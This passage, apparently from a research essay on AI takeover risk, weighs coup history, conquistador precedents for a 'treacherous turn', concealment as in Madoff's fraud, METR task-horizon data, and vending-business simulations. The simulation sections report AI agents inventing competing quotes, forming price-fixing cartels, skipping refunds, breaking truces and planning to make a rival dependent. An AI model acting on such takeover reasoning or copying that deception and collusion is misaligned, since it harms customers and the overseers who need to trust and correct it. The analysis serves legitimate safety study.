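In McGowan's data, plots that never reached the streets outnumber failed attempts, so keeping a plot secret looks harder than winning the fight. But the counts of plots are the least reliable numbers in the table. Powell and Thyne left plots out because the press often misses them and because governments invent them to justify repression. Plots that were abandoned in secret are missing too. Orbach describes a society of middle-ranking Japanese officers who planned to massacre political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas, then backed off when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist.

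Recruiting makes a coup hard to hide. If a plotter needs 20 officers and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting the conversation, the chance that none of them does is about 36%. A general who can give orders to troops without explaining them needs fewer confidants, which may be another reason senior officers succeed more often.

### Three small conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, uses three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that an entity can take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo was responding to several people he had heard claim the opposite. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital had fallen by August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque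 set out to control the Indian Ocean trade by taking its strategic ports, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and had largely succeeded by 1513.

Kokotajlo argues that these men had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but not by a huge margin, and that they knew very little about the places they conquered. He infers that an AI system with modest advantages might also win quickly from a small base. He also sees precedents for a "treacherous turn," in which an AI system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. Cortés entered the Aztec capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage within days.

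Several critics replied that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded, since smallpox killed a large part of the population and helped to set off the Inca civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answered that disease gave Afonso no such help, so it could not have been strictly necessary. Another critic argued that a conqueror has to commit troops to holding an area and can't easily turn its people into soldiers. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés did turn local people into soldiers, and that native allies made up 98% of his army. A third critic doubted that the Spanish had conquered these societies in the sense that matters for AI.

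Historians still dispute how much each factor mattered, and Kokotajlo said at the outset that he was not a historian. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. One list of forecasts from the same debate, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, ranks steel armor and horses above guns but gives the ranking only a 20% chance of being right.

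The three cases differ in how much planning they involved. Cortés knew too little about the Aztecs to plan their defeat before he sailed. He exploited what he found, mainly neighboring peoples' hatred of their Aztec rulers. Pizarro had made two earlier voyages, but his great advantage was arriving just after a civil war. Afonso had the clearest long-range plan and the least need to hide it, because he was carrying out the Portuguese king's policy with the king's ships.

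So opportunity and allies explain the conquests in the Americas better than long plans do. That again weakens the second premise, and it also weakens the claim that a single mistake is fatal. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men, but he took the city fourteen months later. However, he needed a plan much less than he needed the ability to keep replanning and recover from disasters over two years, among enemies, in a place he barely understood. That ability is close to what the objection says AI systems may lack.

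These three cases are also famous victories, and many other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

### A fraud with no final step

Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager and former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, kept a secret for much longer than most plotters. He sent clients statements of trades he had never made and paid withdrawals with other clients' money. He said he began in the early 1990s, but investigators suspected he had started much earlier. By December 2008, the false statements showed about $65 billion in client accounts. That month, clients frightened by the financial crisis asked for about $7 billion that he didn't have, and he confessed to his sons, who reported him.

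Madoff's fraud went undiscovered for years even though every monthly statement left new evidence of it, which seems to contradict the arithmetic of detection. If someone leaves one trace a week for sixteen years and still has an even chance of escaping discovery, the chance of investigators finding any given trace in any given week must be only about two in a million. This calculation assumes that discoveries are independent, which real ones aren't, but it gives an idea of how weak the checking was. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates such firms, received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, according to its inspector general. Its staff examined him several times but never asked an outside party whether his trades had taken place.

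Madoff's fraud was easier to keep secret than a takeover plot because he needed only a small staff who knew parts of the truth, and he did much the same thing every month. This kind of fraud has no final step that the earlier ones build toward, so it takes more persistence than foresight. The fraud gave him money but no control over the regulators, and he could never stop, because stopping would have revealed that the money was gone.

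Someone without a long plan can keep a secret for years, provided that the people who should check trust him. Madoff's fraud at least shows that a secret can last decades. It doesn't show how often that happens, because frauds usually become public by failing, and nobody can count those that are still running or that ended quietly.

### Barnett's objection from history

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that differing values lead powerful agents to violence at all. He opposes the argument, roughly, that powerful agents who don't fully share your values have a reason to take the world from you by force. People already live among others who don't share their values, he says. He fully shares values with almost no one on Earth, yet the rest of the world hasn't disempowered him. If the argument were right, history would contain far more violent takeover attempts than it does.

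Barnett's explanation is that violence is usually a worse way to gain resources than peaceful means. An agent that wants more resources can get rich by trading, working and compromising within a system of laws, without the risk and damage of a war. Making takeover easier doesn't necessarily change this, because the gain over a peaceful bargain may shrink at the same time. In terms of Carlsmith's conditions, Barnett is saying that the best peaceful alternative is usually very good.

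The best reply is that no human has ever been able to take control of the whole world, so the absence of a world takeover is little evidence of what someone with that ability would choose. Barnett allows an exception for an agent vastly more powerful than everyone else combined. Another critic pointed out that Neanderthals died out, largely because of modern humans, even though the considerations that Barnett lists applied to them too. Barnett accepted that such things can happen but denied that they are the rule.

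National governments are a better test than the world, because some people do have the means to seize one, and many have tried. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports that in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when coups were most common, power changed hands through them about as often as through elections. Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts over six decades, or about seven or eight a year.

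Albrecht and colleagues' data suggest that having the means to seize power matters a great deal. Elite officers made 191 of the 477 attempts they recorded, about 40%. A country has perhaps a few dozen elite officers and thousands of others, so elite officers must make many times more attempts per person. They also differ in ways other than opportunity, since ambitious people seek high posts and rivals may threaten those who hold them. But this is roughly what we would expect if power tempts many people and most of them can see that they would fail.

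Barnett's objection holds in a narrower form. Most defense ministers and chiefs of staff never attempt a coup, although some of them could probably succeed. Laws, loyalty, moral scruples, the risk of execution and a comfortable career evidently hold most of them back. So different values and the ability to seize power aren't enough to predict an attempt. Anyone who expects AI systems to behave worse has to explain which of these restraints the systems would lack.

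### Positions, copies and speed

Nearly all the people in the coup data started with an important position. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and that high-ranking officers were the largest group among the leaders. A general may need only a few weeks to plan a coup because he already holds a powerful position, which he may have spent 30 years reaching through ordinary, authorized work. An AI agent with no comparable position would have to build one secretly, which might require the long, exposed plan that the objection describes.

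But companies and governments may give AI agents such positions for ordinary commercial reasons. An agent that runs a company's servers, approves its payments or writes its security software has something like a senior officer's access, and it may not have planned to get it. If a firm lets such agents work for months without review, they also have a long time-span in Jaques's sense, and the same opportunity for concealment that Madoff had. This is a problem for the objection, because an agent useful enough for people to rely on could need a shorter plan to seize power.

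The standard for success in coup data is also low. A junta that holds the capital for seven days counts as successful even if another coup removes it a year later, while an AI takeover has to last. Coup leaders also inherit a working state, with soldiers, tax collectors and power station staff who mostly go on doing their jobs for the new government. There is no record of plotters ruling without the cooperation of their people. The 76.4% success rate can't serve as an estimate for AI, and it isn't even a randomly chosen general's chance of success, because plotters tend to act when they expect to win.

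Copying changes the coordination problem more than any other difference between AI agents and officers. Copies of one model have the same training, so each may be able to predict what the others will do without sounding them out, and no recruit needs persuading, unlike the officers Singh describes. But this similarity also endangers a plot, because if one copy is inclined to report a suspicious request, the others probably are too. And as long as people hold most of the offices, weapons and machinery, the copies would still have to win over humans who are guessing what other humans will do.

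Speed would help most in the few hours when each side is racing to convince the undecided. An AI agent could send every commander a different, well-informed message before the government had finished its first statement, though the government could use AI systems to answer just as fast. Speed would help less with preparation. The German officers of 1944 spent much of their time waiting for someone with access to Hitler and a chance to use a bomb, and thinking faster would not have shortened the wait.

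## How long the useful tasks are that AI now completes

Companies will give AI agents the access a senior officer has only if the agents can do much of that officer's work. The best-known evidence on how much they can do comes from METR, which since 2025 has measured AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take human professionals.

### How METR measures task length

AI models kept scoring better on standard tests, but it was unclear what the scores meant for real work. To address this, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR (2025), in a post with the same title, explained that task length was a useful measure because agents seemed to have most of the knowledge needed for single steps but struggled to string many steps together.

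The measurement has four steps.

1. METR assembles tasks that are self-contained and precisely specified, so that a program can score the result. The set it used in January 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR relies on estimates.
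3. It connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model earned its score by cheating.
4. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success at each task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

For a task of length t, the curve can be written as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

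where h is the 50% horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, at 20% of tasks four times as long and at 10% of tasks nine times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve was about this steep. Later models have flatter curves, which is why their 80% horizons are so far below their 50% horizons.

A time horizon does not measure how long an agent takes to finish a task or how far into the future it cares about outcomes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent that completes a 16-hour task may not care about anything that happens after it hands in the result.

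A large volume of work does not make a task long, either. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split them. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A firm that can divide a year's work into independent one-hour pieces therefore needs agents with a horizon of only about an hour. The first premise of the planning objection is that most paid work can be divided in roughly this way.

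### From half a minute to a working week

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The table gives 50% horizons for later models. The first five come from METR's January 2026 release, before its March correction, and the last is the corrected figure Lee reported in April.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
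|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

The trend is clearly upward, but each figure depends on METR's choice of tasks and on the software that runs the model. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with METR's old software and 164 minutes with the new.

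By May 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. It added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, is based on a new set of tasks called TH2. Some of these would take people far longer than the earlier tasks, and others are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

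That is about 110 days, somewhat slower than the January estimate for the period since 2024 and about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported. If that pace continued, models would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours roughly 20 months after Astra's release in September 2026. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive. If the estimators exaggerate every length by the same proportion, the horizons are too long but the doubling time is still right. If they exaggerate most for the longest tasks, progress looks faster than it is.

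### Where no program can check the answer

METR also added tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

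Models are improving at designing tests. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at this, and it now rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar." That rating seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but it may mean that a design showed some merit without being good enough for METR to adopt.

A plausible explanation for the gap is scarce feedback, which also hampers training for long-range goals. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code thousands of times a day, but it takes months or years to find out whether a research direction was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

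The evidence on judgment tasks is thin, because METR has only a few of them and most of the scoring depends on human opinion. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. METR can say that models' horizon on checkable work doubles every few months, but it has no comparable rate for judgment.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, can solve extremely hard problems but has difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that the model is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one critic's impression, but it is what we would expect from Christiano's argument about outcome-based feedback.

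### Which kind of task a plan for power is

Some steps toward seizing power are as easy to check as any task in METR's set. An agent that tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works. An agent that copies itself to another server can check whether the copy is running, and one that moves money can look up the balance. Developers already train on this kind of quick, clear feedback, and people who defend computer networks pay for the same skills.

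Other steps depend on judgments that nobody can check in time. A plotter has to decide which official to trust, whether investigators have noticed anything, and when to stop hiding. Feedback comes late and from people who may be lying. In 1991, the Soviet plotters had to judge whether their soldiers would obey an order to attack, and they couldn't test this first.

METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones, which Witkin quotes, supports the same conclusion. The tasks are scored automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments, and few of them require an agent to use a limited resource carefully. An AI carrying out a covert plan would be short of several things at once, including money, computing power and people it could trust. It would also face opponents and costly mistakes, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

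So an agent with the strengths METR describes would be much better at breaking into a network than at deciding how to gain lasting control once inside. That supports the objection as applied to takeover, but it is much less reassuring about small unauthorized acts, which may consist entirely of checkable steps.

Three things weaken the support. An AI system doesn't have to match the judgment of the best human experts to beat the people who oppose it, and in the coup data, human plotters often judge badly. The rating for designing tests rose from clearly below METR's bar to borderline in one year. And a system with enough technical skill might choose a route to power that needs little judgment about people, though no one has measured how much skill that would take.

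The same weakness limits the paid work AI can do. Companies pay a great deal for people who choose research directions or judge whom to hire, and AI agents are not yet good at either. As of November 2026, AI is therefore useful mostly for work that can be checked, as the objection assumes.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI

METR gives its tasks to agents that start with no background knowledge of the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead estimates how often the company's agents succeed at the jobs its own researchers give them. It reports success rates for March and October 2026, grouped by how long a person would need to do the job.

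Fitting METR's curve to these rates gives rough horizons. The calculation below places each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer, and draws the curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
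| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it is less reliable because the calculation extrapolates the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Changes in which tasks the researchers gave the AI could also have shifted either figure.

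In October, OpenAI's agents had an implied 50% horizon of a little over two hours, while GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from how people estimate time. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need two hours for a job that would take a newcomer two days.

Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI gives three of the figures in this table, and iXBT reports the other two from the same study.

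| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering a technical question | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train or evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Code that serves a model to users has the lowest success rate in these figures even though it is easy to test, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that AI does best where a program can check the answer. The jobs with success rates near the top may be shorter, and a large system of existing code is hard to change without breaking something else. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates for a broader grouping of tasks from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

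OpenAI researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mainly from people, according to iXBT. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the earliest stage said they had developed a few solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention but was not at all sure this would last.

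These are a company's estimates about its own product, drawn from a workplace with unusually skilled users and almost unlimited access to the models. An ordinary firm might well see lower success rates, but agents might also do better at office work that is simpler than AI research.

### Naam's case against the graphs

The author and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that charts of benchmark horizons badly mislead people about what AI can do. He used the OpenAI figures and similar ones that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. He found that, at an 80% success rate, AI completes real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and tool faults.

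Naam compared these with what forecasters would predict. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five extra points on this index, so a new model's score can be used to estimate its horizon. Naam says this method overestimates OpenAI's real horizon by a factor of 33 and Google's by a factor of 41, which implies predictions of about nine hours and six hours. He says *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly, overestimates real horizons by a factor of more than 100.

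Naam's explanations are that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks, because a computer has to score them, and that METR's human times come from generally skilled people rather than experts in the particular job. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

METR agrees with much of this. It says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that its task times are for someone new to the project, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. So Naam's criticism applies less to METR's measurement than to what other people have inferred from it. Benjamin Todd, who founded the organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index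 to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The OpenAI data suggest that few people who gave an agent a 30-hour job from their own work would find that it had finished the job.

Part of the gap also comes from a difference in units. Naam accepts an estimate that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be only three- or fourfold.

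The choice of an 80% success rate matters even more. At METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. At the pace of the implied 80% horizon in the OpenAI table, closing it would take nearly eight years, and at the pace of the implied 50% horizon, a little over two years. All three calculations use rough inputs, so a forecast would have to cover most of that range.

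Naam's threshold suits some purposes better than others. An employer who can check the work and try again may accept an agent that succeeds half the time. But exposure ends a covert plan, so a plotter needs a success rate on each step well above 80%. If the 50% horizon is growing much faster than the 80% horizon, AI is becoming useful faster than it is becoming reliable, as one would expect if the planning objection is right.

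### How fast AI research is going

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct challenge to Naam's skepticism. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models better than any the public had seen. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

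In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi takes the report as strong evidence that progress is accelerating, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the acceleration is clear only in unreleased models, so someone looking only at public ones could still think the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

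Rodriguez limits the finding to easily measured tasks, where Naam expects AI to look best. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR ruled out extra computing power as the main cause. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other AI developers.

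Both sides could be largely right. Agents that reliably finish only short tasks might still double the speed of research if researchers had thousands of them waiting and people to choose among the results. The speed-up would then be evidence for the first premise, since short, supervised work would have produced it.

### How long agents work without a person stepping in

In late 2025, Anthropic said that its Claude model could work alone for more than 30 hours and had built a workplace chat application in that time. METR's 50% horizons for Anthropic's models that autumn were between two and five and a half hours. The two claims are compatible because the 30 hours are elapsed time in a successful demonstration, which shows that a long unattended run was possible but not how often such runs succeeded.

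In OpenAI's September figures, tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene more than half the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The October success rate of 35% for tasks of that length is consistent with this. TechRadar also reports that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

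But each person is supervising more and more AI work. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent-workday. Agent-workdays per researcher per day rose from 0.5 to 5.7. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16.

This reduces the time available for checking. A researcher who spends an eight-hour day supervising half an agent-workday has two hours to check each hour of an agent's work. With 5.7 agent-workdays, that falls to about ten and a half minutes. The pieces of work may be as short as before, but no one can read everything the agents produce. The premise that useful work comes in pieces someone can check could therefore stay true while people check a shrinking share of them.

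### What short tasks earn, and why developers want longer ones

OpenAI's researchers evidently find short, supervised tasks valuable. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up 62% from September, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. The company's own costs are presumably lower. It also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's people and 30% of its computing power.

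This strongly supports the first premise in one industry. The praised agents fail at about half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that researchers rarely used the agents for high-level planning, and that people still set priorities and assessed results. So far, useful AI has not needed year-long plans or goals beyond the current job.

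The same figures show why developers want to lengthen the tasks. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes briefing an agent and checking its work, and does the job personally whenever the agent fails. On average, the researcher saves

pL − 15 minutes,

where L is the length of the task in minutes and p is the agent's chance of success. At OpenAI's October rates, a three-hour task saves about 68 minutes and a six-hour task about 111 minutes, even though the agent fails at the longer task more often. A 16-minute task with an 80% success rate saves nothing, because briefing and checking take longer than the agent saves. The longer task remains the better deal unless it takes at least 43 more minutes to brief and check.

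So customers and developers have a reason to give agents longer tasks well before agents can do them reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that replaced a researcher would have to choose research directions and judge results that arrive slowly. METR found models worst at this kind of work, and developers will be paid to train them for it.

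## Tests of sustained planning in simulated businesses, strategy games and network attacks

METR's agents work alone on a task that ends when they hand in the result. To take power, an agent would have to follow a plan for much longer while people tried to stop it. Several groups have built tests that partly resemble this, in which agents run a shop for months of simulated time, compete with rivals in strategy games, or attack a practice network.

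### A vending machine and $500

The startup Andon Labs tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), designed the simulation *Vending-Bench* with no hard steps, so that a failure would mostly reflect an inability to sustain the work.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find wholesalers, order drinks and snacks by email, tell a helper program to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another AI model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how much customers buy at each price. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model played five times. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, played once for five hours. The score is net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

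| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 16% |

On average, four of the nine models ended with less than the $500 they started with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human player on average, but it sold nothing in at least one run. In its shortest run, it believed an order had arrived before it had, so its helper had nothing to put in the machine. It then decided the business was failing and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

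Every model had runs that went wrong like this, and few of those runs recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when a model's working memory filled up, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

The human player got through 67 simulated days in five hours, so a full year at that pace would take about 27 hours. By METR's measure, a simulated year of vending counts as a task of a few working days. The work repeats the same routine, like Madoff's monthly statements. The test measures persistence more than foresight, and the models of early 2025 lacked persistence.

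### Do newer models still lose the thread?

Andon Labs later made the simulation harder in Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, each run lasts a simulated year, some suppliers cheat, deliveries come late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,182.

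An agent that turns $500 into $11,000 has kept its simulated business going past the first few weeks. But this record is less than 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would earn. Nobody seems to have earned that much in the simulation.

Progress has also been uneven. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did much worse than several older Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares its failures to those of much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership." It often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

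Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the highest setting to the next one down. The company suspects that long reasoning fills the model's working memory sooner, so the software running the model condenses the history and details are lost. This condensing happened more than twice as often at the highest setting. If the company is right, part of the problem is how the software manages memory, which developers may be able to fix without a better model.

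*AutoVend* (2026) tests language models on running a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. The agent has to predict which machines will run short and decide whether a trip is worth its cost, which takes more planning ahead than running one machine. Four of the five models did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules.

### How agents treat suppliers and rivals

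Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each is instructed to make more money than the others. In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

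Opus 5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, after recognizing at one point that price-fixing could break US competition law. Across all runs, it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Over six runs, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

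Agents faced no penalty for misconduct. They could report it to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply, and nothing happened afterward. A real shop that never paid refunds would lose customers and perhaps a lawsuit.

Refunds also cost the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, only about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, and it still earned more than Opus 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier round. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing schemes, and it finished behind Opus 4.8, which accepted invitations to join them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never did.

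In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is strong evidence that both models sometimes form cartels, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 does so more often, because a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models had the same tendency. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model avoids the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect.

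Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain," and then dictate his prices. This looks more like a bid for power than lying about a refund does. Andon Labs had seen three earlier Claude models use supplies as leverage in this way. Fable 5's plan has several steps, and control over the rival is useful only as a means to more profit, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

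The plan also served the goal that Andon Labs had assigned, and the instructions rewarded winning at a rival's expense. Human business owners make similar plans, often legally. So the result supports the narrower claim that agents with a target and a deadline will seek some leverage when nobody punishes them for it, even if they don't care what happens after the simulated year.

The agents' behavior is harder to interpret because they knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. A model might be more honest with real people, or it might be more careful only where it expects someone to check. Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down misconduct mostly because it feared punishment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic called the model its "most aligned model to date" on an automated behavioral audit. That result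 doesn't rule out cheating in a simulated business, because a model may behave well across many ordinary test conversations and still cheat when its only instruction is to make money.

### A real shop with mischievous customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, found suppliers and set prices, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

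Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius also got software to track customers and orders, a web browser, and a record of what it had paid for each item. The business then rarely had a week with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London.

One of the most effective changes was a simple requirement that Claudius check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. Prices rose and waiting times got longer, but the quotes became realistic. In the earlier error model's terms, the checks raised the share of mistakes that the agent caught before they did damage.

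Adding a second agent as a manager helped much less. The company gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash, to stop it from giving things away. Seymour approved about eight of Claudius's requests to be lenient for every one it refused, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence." Both ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses.

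Customers found other ways to mislead Claudius. One employee persuaded it, with no evidence, that a department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg." Another suggestion changed the name to "Big Mihir," after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until someone told them it was illegal.

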